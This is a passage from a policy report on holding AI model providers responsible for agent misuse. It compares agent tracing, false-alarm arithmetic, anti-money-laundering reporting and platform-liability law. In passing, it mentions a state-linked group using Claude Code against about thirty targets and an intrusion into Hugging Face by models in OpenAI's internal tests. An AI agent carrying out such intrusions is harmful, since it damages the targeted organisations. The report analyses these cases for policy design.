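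The protocol doesn't cover agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own infrastructure, because no provider has a log to search. It can still cover open-weight models when a company hosts them and sells access. The paper argues that serious operators often rely on hosted models anyway, and cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. But Anthropic reported that case itself, and a provider can only report campaigns that pass through its systems, so such cases cannot show how many operators already run their own models.

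A duty to answer tracing requests would need to cover a provider's own agents as well as its customers'. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the company could have planted a marked file and asked every large provider to look for it. But the models were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so a search of customers' accounts alone would have found nothing.

### False alarms among a million accounts

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when culprits are rare. Suppose a model API provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to fraudsters. A check that catches 90% of the fraudsters' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 fraudsters' accounts and 9,999 innocent ones.

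- Fraudsters flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Innocent customers flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged accounts are guilty. If the provider closed them all, it would shut out about 111 honest customers for every fraudster. Catching the last ten fraudsters would hardly change this ratio, because the system wrongly flags 1% of nearly a million honest customers.

A signal from another firm can help much more. Suppose a bank runs its own check on the same customers, also catching 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flagging 1% of the innocent, and that its errors are independent of the provider's. If the two firms act only when both checks flag a customer, they catch 0.90 × 90 = 81 fraudsters and wrongly flag 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100, innocent customers. Nearly half of the customers flagged by both are fraudsters, but the firms miss nine fraudsters whom the provider alone would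 have caught.

It is a strong assumption that the two firms' mistakes are unrelated, because the same honest business can look odd to both. An honest letting agency looks odd to the provider because it sends similar messages to hundreds of strangers, and to the bank because those strangers then send it deposits. If the bank wrongly flags 10% of the innocent customers the provider has already flagged, both firms will have flagged about 1,000 innocent customers, and only one in thirteen of the customers flagged by both will be guilty. The best second signal comes from a firm that sees a different kind of evidence. Checking the rental website for copied photographs would do more to clear honest agencies than another count of messages or payments.

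Firms also have to know they are talking about the same customer. The provider may have only an email address and a payment card, while the bank has a legal name and an account number, so combining their checks requires shared identifiers and permission to exchange the data. If the firms instead acted whenever either check raised a flag, they would catch 99 fraudsters and flag nearly 20,000 innocent customers.

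The same calculation applies to tracing. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active during the search window and one of them belongs to the scam agent. At the 1.5% false-match rate in the tests, the provider's search would return about 150 unrelated conversations along with the scam agent's. A second search with freshly chosen traits would reduce these to two or three if the errors were independent, and would have about a 93% chance of keeping the scam agent on the list if its operator was not evading the search. On web pages, where the false-match rate was 10.6%, a single search would return over a thousand unrelated sessions. *Who Owns This Agent?* therefore treats matches as candidates for review and says the threshold should depend on the consequences of a false match.

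How much error is acceptable depends on what the firm does next. A bank that delays a suspicious payment for an hour and phones the customer causes little inconvenience to each innocent person it flags, but a cloud host that deletes a server may destroy an honest business. With the single check above, the provider could reasonably ask 10,000 customers a question or have software examine their accounts more closely, but it could not justify closing those accounts.

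## What anti-money-laundering duties have achieved and cost

For decades, banks have screened millions of customers for rare crimes under laws against money laundering, the practice of making criminal earnings look lawful. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, recommends the standards, and almost every country now requires banks to report suspicious transactions. Few gatekeeping duties have lasted as long or cost as much, so the record of these laws is a good guide to what a similar duty on AI firms might achieve.

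### What a bank has to do

Suppose the man who advertises flats he does not own opens an account at a US bank. For the KYC check, the bank collects and verifies his name, date of birth, address and an identification number. It also needs to know roughly what the account is for, so that it can recognise activity that does not fit. If he says he is a photographer, a run of $900 deposits from strangers followed by quick withdrawals will look odd.

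The bank then has to monitor the account, usually with software that sends alerts to its staff. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) describes two kinds of report that can follow. A bank files a currency transaction report on any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it suspects the customer. Launderers know the threshold and split their deposits to stay below it, so in 1996 the United States added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which covers anything the bank considers suspicious. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn a simple rule for avoiding a report and banks have to keep up with new methods.

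A US bank normally has 30 days after detecting the suspicious facts to send the SAR to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. It must not tell the customer about the report, who might otherwise move the money or destroy evidence. The bank decides separately whether to stop a payment or close the account.

According to *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023), financial intelligence units investigate suspicious transaction reports and pass the relevant ones to police and prosecutors. Banks that neglect their anti-money-laundering duties risk fines, and in serious cases their most senior staff risk criminal charges.

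TD Bank's anti-money-laundering failure was among the largest. In October 2024 its US arm pleaded guilty to charges including conspiracy to launder money, and the bank agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, or about $18.3 trillion. The bank had the records it needed but did not examine them. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

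Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises a long evidence review by the criminologists Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, reports that regulators have fined virtually every large US and western European bank for laundering violations. Many of the cases involved the board of directors. Launderers can be profitable customers, which gives a bank a reason not to look closely. Fines may not change that, because studies found that they either had no effect on a bank's share price or raised it.

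### What happens to the reports

US institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also cites FinCEN, shows filings rising too but gives 4.1 million for the calendar year. The two periods share nine months, so the difference in dates explains little of the gap.

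It is harder to learn how many of these reports anyone uses. FinCEN instead publishes the share of investigations in which a report exists. At the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, 88.6% of the cases opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank filing on the main subject. That figure includes routine cash reports, and a suspect who handles a lot of money will probably have some filings whether or not they help the investigation. The share of investigations that started from a filing is more informative. It was 11.7%, and 89.3% of those started from a SAR, so roughly one investigation in ten began because a bank or similar firm reported a suspicion.

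Subjects of FBI investigations in the five programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 of the year's SARs, or 0.4% of the total, and a suspect's name in a report does not prove that the report helped. Other agencies also use SARs, and some reports will become useful years later, but the great majority probably play no part in any case. Anthony (2026), a critic at the Cato Institute, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding the full data needed to evaluate the system.

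Italy offers a more direct measure. Nazzari and Aziani (2025), in *From (Possible) Detection to Action*, followed reports filed between 2009 and 2021 and found that one in 16 contributed relevant information to criminal proceedings already under way, while one in 99 led to a new investigation. About 88% of the new proceedings concerned offences other than money laundering, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion. Nazzari and Aziani also noted a possible decline in accuracy as the number of reports grew. That number has kept growing, and Italy's financial intelligence unit received a record 162,000 reports in 2025, according to Ursino's *That is why civil servants do not report possible offences*.

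### Whether the duties reduce crime

The best-known and harshest estimate of the system's effect comes from Pol (2020), *Anti-money laundering*, which concluded that the policy has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

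Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive. The $3 trillion figure is a guess, because criminals do not report their income. Estimates of spending also vary, and one reported by Wired-Gov is over $200 billion for 2023. But the recovery rate would be low even if the data contained large errors. If criminal income were only a third of Pol's figure, authorities would still recover just 0.3% of it.

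A low recovery rate is weak evidence that the duties have little effect, because it doesn't measure deterrence. A fraudster who abandons a scheme because no bank will open an account for him leaves nothing to confiscate. The price of laundering is a better indicator of deterrence. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers keep 5% to 15% of the money they handle. If banks' checks made laundering harder, that fee should rise and some crimes should become unprofitable.

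Nazzari and Reuter concluded that there is "simply no evidence" that laundering is declining or has become harder or more expensive (quoted in Sharman 2025, *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*). One reason is that many criminals hardly need a bank. Drug dealers receive cash and can spend it on new stock and everyday expenses.

FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, disputed this verdict at the conference. He called the system a work in progress and said the next round of country evaluations would put more weight on effectiveness. Another objection was that nobody knows how much laundering there would be without the controls. That is a fair reason not to call the system a failure, but it also means the system's defenders cannot show that it deters crime.

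Statistical work has not settled how much these duties achieve. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, compared the reports filed in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with later convictions. More reports were followed by more convictions, both across countries and within each country over time. But reports per person more than tripled on average over the period, and two numbers that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Once the researchers allowed for trends common to all the countries, the link became much smaller and statistically insignificant. They did not test whether reporting prevents crime, and a count of laundering convictions leaves out the fraud and tax cases that made up most of the new proceedings in Italy.

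The evidence that reporting duties help investigators build cases is stronger than the evidence that they deter crime. Even Nazzari and Reuter accept that the reports help police build cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and others who handle large sums, by adding details or corroborating what investigators already know. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 people who search the reports, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, although FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

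Acting quickly can also recover stolen money. Under its Rapid Response Program, FinCEN contacts its counterparts abroad after a victim of online fraud has sent money overseas. In fiscal 2025 the programme received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that sum and returned $95.5 million to victims during the year. This rate covers only reported transfers, so it is not comparable with Pol's 0.1%, which is a share of all criminal income. The programme also starts from a complaint rather than a bank's suspicion. But it does show that a bank can stop stolen money if it learns in time which payment to look for.

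### Why higher fines can produce worse information

Takáts built a model to explain how a reporting system can fill up with useless reports. A bank handles a transaction that may be money laundering. If the bank monitors the transaction, it gets an imperfect signal, either high or low, and then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

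The bank files when the expected fine for staying silent is greater than the cost of a report:

β × I × F > c

Here β is the probability of laundering given the signal, I is the chance that investigators discover the truth about an unreported transaction, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing.

Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.11% chance. If a report costs $50 and investigators uncover one in ten unreported laundering cases, the bank will report high-signal transactions once the fine exceeds about $6,000, and low-signal ones too once it exceeds about $446,000. The table shows the result for 100,000 transactions, assuming that monitoring is free and the investigators' effort is fixed.

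| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $6,000 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $6,000 to $446,000 | High-signal transactions | 10,800 | 900, or one in 12 |
| Above $446,000 | Everything | 100,000 | 1,000, or one in 100 |

In the last row, the bank has reported every launderer but has told the government nothing about where to look. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". As fines rise, prosecutions first increase, then fall back to the level they would have had without any reports. Society ends up worse off than with no fines, because banks pay for monitoring and paperwork that don't help the government find launderers.

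His first remedy is to lower the fines until banks stop reporting weak suspicions. His second is to give banks with a good reporting record a safe harbour, a period without fines. His third is to charge a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double both thresholds, so a bank facing a $500,000 fine would go back to reporting only high-signal transactions. The authorities could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to discourage weak reports, not to raise revenue.

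The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Governments investigate serious crimes harder, which raises I and already gives the bank more reason to file. Raising the fine, F, as well can push the bank into reporting everything. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States increased both investigation and fines.

Events in the United States were consistent with the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed annually grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The evidence is thin, though, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and Takáts had to rely on rough estimates to argue that the amount of laundering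 was stable.

The Italian evidence is mixed. Jensen and colleagues quote a study by Pellegrina and others which found Italian bankers "likely to cry wolf". But *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections and found that inspections increased reporting, and not only of low-quality reports, so pressure on a lax bank can produce useful information. The two results are compatible if some banks face too little pressure and others too much. A regulator would then do better to inspect the lax banks than to raise fines for everyone.

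### Customers whom banks drop

A bank can also protect itself by serving fewer customers it might have to report. If a money-transfer firm brings in $5,000 a year and costs $20,000 to check properly, the bank will close the firm's account even if the firm has done nothing wrong. This is called de-risking, and Sharman traces it to contradictory instructions from authorities, who told banks to judge customers individually but also threatened to fine them for keeping clients who turned out to be too risky. Banks responded by dropping whole classes of customers, such as firms that send migrants' earnings home.

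Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks, which make payments on behalf of banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue, about two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported difficulties with banking, such as delayed transfers. Banks also leave small markets because profits are low, so neither figure isolates the effect of money-laundering rules. The evidence on whole countries is mostly descriptive. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, South Sudan has trouble securing international finance and has lost development assistance because it cannot comply with FATF's recommendations.

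Pol's comparison of compliance costs with recovered funds omits these losses. A bank does not record what a family in Juba loses when a transfer fails to arrive, and the family, unlike a regulator, cannot fine the bank.

### Reforms in the United States and Europe

US regulators have begun to reduce the paperwork. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they do not have to document decisions not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). That change addresses the over-reporting in Takáts's model, because a bank that must document its decision not to file has one more reason to file.

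Cash transaction reports are an obvious candidate for cuts. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, that law enforcement accessed only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Adjusted for inflation since 1972, the $10,000 filing threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023, and such a threshold would have removed at least 90% of filings each year.

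The European Union is centralising supervision instead. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in Frankfurt in July 2025 and is due to supervise some of the riskiest institutions directly from 2028. Article 75 will let banks share information about customers, which should help them recognise patterns that no single bank can see. Sharman reports that a lawyer criticised the article for trying to uphold both information sharing and strict data protection without reconciling them. If banks have to resolve that conflict at their own risk, they will probably share very little.

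### What would carry over to AI agents

Targeted searches would transfer well to AI agents. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, police can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects, and received 64,259 positive responses. The protocol for tracing an agent through its provider's logs works similarly, but the search is easier for banks because they can look for a name, while the provider has to match the content of a conversation.

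Information sharing between firms is also worth copying, but permission alone may not achieve much. Section 314(b) lets US financial institutions exchange information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 have registered to do so. But only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such an exchange. AI companies and banks would need a reason, as well as legal permission, to combine their evidence against a suspected scammer.

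Mass reporting is a much less promising model. A provider's software could draft a report on every flagged conversation at almost no cost, and Takáts warned that cheaper reporting makes excessive reporting more likely. In the earlier example, a provider facing heavy fines for each missed fraudster would file reports on all 10,089 flags from its million accounts. AI misuse has no established equivalent of a financial intelligence unit to read them. The reports would also be more intrusive than a bank's, because they would include what customers wrote and not only what they paid.

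Providers do have one advantage over the bank in the model. Takáts assumes that a bank can send only a crude signal and that nobody can later reconstruct what it knew. A provider that keeps its logs can attach the relevant exchange to a report, and an inspector can later check whether the decision to file or not was reasonable. Penalties could then depend on the quality of the provider's judgement as well as on whether it missed a crime.

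Deadlines would need to be far shorter than the 30 days a bank has to file a SAR. That suits an investigation into last year's accounts, but the typical victim of the flat scam pays on the third day. The Rapid Response Program is a better precedent than the SAR because it can freeze a payment before the money disappears. A provider could similarly pause an agent while a person reviews what it has done.

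The secrecy rule fits only some cases. It makes sense to hide a report from an operator who is running a fraud. But if the repair shop's agent is ordering brake pads by mistake, forbidding the provider to warn the owner would prolong the damage. A provider often cannot tell at first whether it is seeing a crime or a mistake, so a law that copied the banking rule would have to specify when the provider may contact the customer.

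## What platform liability has done to misuse and to lawful users

Banks mostly report their customers to the authorities, whereas online platforms take down users' posts and close their accounts. Lawmakers have tried at least four ways to deal with platform misuse, from broad immunity to long prison terms. The results matter for AI agents because a model API provider or cloud host with a duty to prevent misuse would also have to decide whom to cut off.

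| Law | What a platform must do | What it risks otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) | Nothing, for most content that users publish | Generally nothing |
| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or DMCA (1998) | Remove material after a copyright holder's notice, and terminate repeat infringers | Loss of a safe harbour against copyright claims |
| US sex-trafficking law FOSTA (2018) | Avoid promoting or facilitating prostitution | Prison for those who run it, and damages to victims |
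| EU Digital Services Act, or DSA (in full force since 2024) | Act on notices of illegal content, explain its decisions and hear appeals | Fines, and loss of its exemption from liability |

### Broad immunity

Section 230 generally shields technology companies from liability for what their users publish, and the Supreme Court has so far avoided a major ruling on its scope, according to Howe (2023) in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*. A second clause of Section 230 protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith, which solves the problem of the Prodigy case, in which screening exposed a service to liability. The EU long had no such clause. As Lefouili and Madio (2022) explain in *The economics of platform liability*, a survey of economic research, an EU platform was immune only while it did not know about illegal material, so looking for it put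 that immunity at risk.

A platform that is immune from liability still polices misuse that costs it money. A video site for families will remove violent clips because viewers and advertisers would otherwise leave. But a marketplace has little reason to remove imitation designer shoes if its buyers like them and the brand's owner sells elsewhere. Lefouili and Madio add that even a platform's users have little influence if they cannot easily leave, as when all their friends are on the same social network.

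Intermediaries can take drastic action against a service even when no law requires it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler, a social network that did not moderate content, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it.

It is hard to measure how much misuse has resulted from immunity, because Section 230 has covered platforms across the United States since 1996, leaving no comparable group without it. Wrongful removals are just as hard to count, because the law does not require platforms to record or explain them.

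### Notice and takedown

Under the DMCA's safe harbour, a platform that stores users' material can avoid liability for their copyright infringement if it removes material when a copyright holder sends a notice. It must also reasonably enforce a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) stresses that compliance is optional. A platform that does not comply loses the safe harbour but is not automatically liable.

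Google's search engine received a few dozen copyright takedown notices in all of 2008 and about two million a day by 2016, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. Copyright holders now use software to find and report infringing links, and many of the reports are doubtful.

The best-known evidence comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). It examined a sample of about 1,800 of the 108 million takedown requests that Google Search received during six months of 2013 (Karaganis and Urban, 2015, *The rise of the robo notice*). More than 28% were questionable. Nearly 5% did not target the material they complained about, and another 24% raised other concerns, such as whether the use was lawful "fair use". If the sample was representative, Google received about 30 million questionable requests in those six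 months.

A questionable request does not always lead to a wrongful removal, since Google could refuse it and some doubtful claims may have been valid. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google paid for the research and that the notices went mostly to Google. The second point is a fair reason not to apply the 28% figure to every platform, but it does not undermine the result for Google Search, the largest recipient in the data.

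Humans and software made different mistakes in copyright takedown notices. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) found that faulty automated notices mostly misidentified the work, while small copyright holders more often made weak legal claims. Better matching software would help with misidentification but not with weak claims.

Lefouili and Madio describe a model by De Chiara and colleagues that explains why senders may not fix their software. A platform challenges a notice only if the material is valuable enough to keep. Otherwise it removes the material, and a sender who expects this has no reason to become more accurate. A bank or security firm that sent automated complaints about AI agents would be in the same position if cutting off a small customer cost the model API provider very little.

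There is less evidence on whether the DMCA reduced infringement. Two million notices a day show that infringement remained common, but not how common it would have been without them. A lawsuit against Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, produced some figures on terminating repeat infringers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music firms sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, then suspended service in stages, then considered termination after the thirteenth.

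Cox said that its warnings and suspensions ended 98% of the infringement identified. Sony replied that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Both figures could be right, since most people may stop after a warning and Cox may have kept the few who didn't for their subscription fees. The 98% covers only infringement that the music companies' software could detect, so a subscriber who switched to a less visible method might count as having stopped.

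### When US courts hold a service liable for its users

A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion, and the Supreme Court threw out the verdict on 25 March 2026. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright holder can prove intent in two ways:

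- The provider induced the infringement, as when file-sharing companies marketed their software as a tool for copying music.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people could use it to watch programmes later.

An internet provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving a customer it knows to be an infringer. The Court also noted that a provider can match an internet address to an account, but if someone downloads music illegally in a coffee shop, it cannot tell which person there did it.

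All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, rejected the majority's reasoning. She argued that it makes the DMCA's safe harbour obsolete, because internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of the liability it protects them from. A provider could now sell a connection to a customer who admits that a competitor cut him off for piracy. The majority answered that the DMCA only creates defences and that Congress normally says so expressly when it wants to make one party liable for another's wrong. Whoever is right about the statute, a safe harbour changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm would otherwise be liable.

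The ruling soon affected other cases. Record companies dropped similar suits against other internet providers, and one of the last defendants asked a court to dismiss its case, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. But a US judge refused to cancel the judgment against a Ukrainian host that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" services, according to Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. Such advertising looks much more like inducement than anything Cox did.

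Outside copyright, the leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian killed in an ISIS attack in 2017, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism, alleging that they had knowingly hosted ISIS material, recommended it to users and done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. To aid and abet a wrong, a defendant must "consciously and culpably" take part in it so as to help it succeed, and the family had not alleged that ISIS received special treatment. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court as "leery" of imposing liability for "mere passive nonfeasance", or failure to act.

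Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* reports that Justice Jackson called the decision narrow, partly because the case had ended before anyone established the facts. But in 2025 the Court applied the same principles to Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. Although the manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns unlawfully, Mexico lost, in part because it had not identified any specific criminal sale.

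Specific knowledge may therefore matter. In her *Cox* opinion, Sotomayor wrote that someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable even without wanting the shooting. A model API provider's general knowledge that some customers run scams would probably not make it liable under *Taamneh*. If the provider received a detailed complaint about the account behind the flat scam and did nothing, it would be closer to Sotomayor's example.

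Neither ruling settles such a case, because *Cox* is about copyright and *Taamneh* is about an anti-terrorism statute, while a victim of fraud might sue under state law. But the Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement. Both decisions also show that the Court is reluctant to punish a general-purpose service for failing to act. US lawmakers who want to make such a firm a gatekeeper will probably have to write the duty into a statute.

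### Liability for one kind of misuse

Congress enacted such a statute, FOSTA, in April 2018. It made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the platform's contribution to sex trafficking. Victims of these aggravated offences can sue for damages.

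Prosecutors hardly used the new offence. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the Justice Department had brought one case under it by March 2021. No victim had received restitution or damages, and the only civil claim had been dismissed. Officials said that the law was new and that other statutes worked well. Prosecutors had brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such sites between 2014 and 2020, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering laws. In *Federal Watchdog*, a GAO director told Filter that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years, and that prosecutors might choose it for its longer sentences.

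A criminal law can deter without many prosecutions, so the sites' behaviour is a better test of FOSTA than the number of prosecutions. Many sites closed, suspended their US operations or moved abroad, mainly to Europe. But federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex, five days before FOSTA became law, and GAO concluded that nobody can separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law.

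The trade itself moved to other sites, an example of displacement, in which misuse moves from a policed service to an unpoliced one. The same thing had happened in 2010, when the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers moved to Backpage. After 2018 they scattered, and reports by the anti-trafficking group Polaris and the software company childsafe.ai found fierce competition for Backpage's former users and no dominant national site. Data from the Human Trafficking Institute show the same shift in new federal trafficking cases, with fewer involving Backpage and more involving other platforms. But court cases don't measure how much trafficking there was, only where prosecutors found it.

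Displacement also made investigations harder. GAO reports that police had more trouble gathering tips and evidence because sites had moved overseas, platforms used complex payment systems, and social media use had increased. A large US site had given investigators one place to look and a company that US courts could reach.

No one has counted the lawful posts that platforms removed because of FOSTA. The law most clearly harmed people who sold sex without being trafficked. According to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*, studies suggest that it probably put them in greater danger, because they lost websites they had used to advertise and communicate, and some had to work on the street. Prostitution is illegal in almost all of the United States, so many of them were not lawful users in the strict sense. But Congress passed the law to protect people from exploitation, and putting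 people in greater danger is a harm whatever their legal status.

### Reasons and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses moderation mistakes more directly. Platforms must explain each moderation decision and offer an internal complaint procedure, as heise online's *50 million times right* describes. Users can then turn to an independent dispute body. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the law journal eucrim describes as risks from a platform's design and large-scale effects. These platforms must have an independent audit every year.

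In the two years after the Act took full effect, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This rate can't be applied to all decisions, because users are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and many others never appeal. It also can't be compared with the 28% of DMCA requests that were questionable, because that figure counts doubtful complaints before anyone has acted on them.

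Independent bodies disagreed with the platforms even more often. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it considered between November 2024 and August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). These samples are tiny and unusual. Appeals Centre Europe also accepts complaints about harmful content that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so an overturned decision is not always a wrongful removal.

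Platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, and 1% to remove content reported as illegal. A right of appeal that covered only legally required removals would have missed nearly all of these decisions. The same would probably be true of AI agents, because a provider that wants to avoid trouble can forbid more in its usage policy than the law does.

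The Commission's figures cover corrected mistakes but do not show whether illegal content has become rarer. Szczepanski (2026), in *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation*, reads the data as evidence that automatic moderation became stricter once the Act applied. If so, the Act may have caused some of the mistakes that its appeals procedure later corrected.

### Prices, entry and screening

Liability affects lawful users as well as misuse, because a platform can change how it does business in response. Suppose a rental website charges landlords $50 per advert, and a new law requires it to check who owns each flat, which costs $20 per check. The site raises its fee to $65. Some landlords leave, so tenants find fewer flats. Some tenants then leave too, which makes the site less useful to the remaining landlords. But if the checks drive out fraudsters, tenants may trust the site more and honest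 landlords may get more enquiries.

Lefouili and Madio show that both outcomes are possible, depending on whom the platform charges and how much each group values the other. Their survey relies mostly on economic models, so it gives the direction of an effect more often than its size. In one such model, from *Platform Liability and Innovation* by Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, a marketplace liable for counterfeits may raise its commission so much that the law hurts the brand owners it was meant to protect, and they develop fewer new products.

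Large platforms may gain from strict rules even though their own costs rise. They already have lawyers and years of user data for training detection software, which new competitors lack. Small firms, however, have less to lose in a lawsuit. Lefouili and Madio discuss placing extra duties only on very large platforms. That would protect new entrants, but wrongdoers could move to smaller services, as they did after Backpage closed.

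Stricter liability should lead platforms to spend more on screening, and manufacturers may make safer goods if they expect platforms to catch unsafe ones. Other effects are unwelcome. A platform may demand identity documents and then use the data for advertising. Copyright holders may watch for infringement less carefully once the platform does it for them. A platform that fears a large claim for leaving material up, and almost none for taking it down, will also remove lawful material that looks doubtful.

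Liability would lead some platforms to change what they sell. A marketplace that is liable for other people's goods may prefer to buy and resell them itself, because it can then inspect them. A model API provider might stop selling access to outside developers and offer only its own agents, with tools it controls. The provider would see more of what its agents do, but lawful users, such as the owner of a repair shop, would have fewer agents to choose from.

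### How an agent differs from a post

A post stays up until someone removes it. If a platform takes down an illegal video a day after receiving a notice, it still keeps later viewers from seeing it, and it can restore the video if the removal was a mistake. But an agent's acts are often over before anyone complains. The victim of the flat scam discovers the fraud a week after paying, so her complaint can protect later victims but not her. A policy like Cox's, which terminates users only after 13 notices, would let the operator finish and move on.

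To send a notice, a victim also has to know which company to send it to. A copyright holder can send Google the link to a pirated film, but the victim of an agent usually doesn't know which company runs the agent's model. And a platform reviewing a post can generally see the whole post, while each firm involved in running an agent has only part of the evidence, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Mistakes also have different consequences. Removing a post usually leaves the rest of the account intact, but cutting off an agent's model or server stops everything the agent was doing, lawful or not. If a provider wrongly suspends the repair shop's account for a week, the shop runs out of brake pads before it regains access.

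The DMCA's repeat-infringer rule and the DSA's appeals procedure carry over to AI agents better than the removal of individual items does, because both can apply to an operator's account. They would have to work much faster. A provider could pause a suspicious agent, tell the operator why unless it suspects a crime, and have a person decide any appeal the same day.

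## Model API providers as gatekeepers

To counter misuse, a model API provider can verify who opens an account, keep its model's most dangerous abilities for vetted users, and screen each request and answer. It can also link accounts that belong to one operator, suspend them, and warn victims and the authorities. As of late 2026, the largest providers do all of this to some degree, mostly by choice.

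### Verifying the account holder

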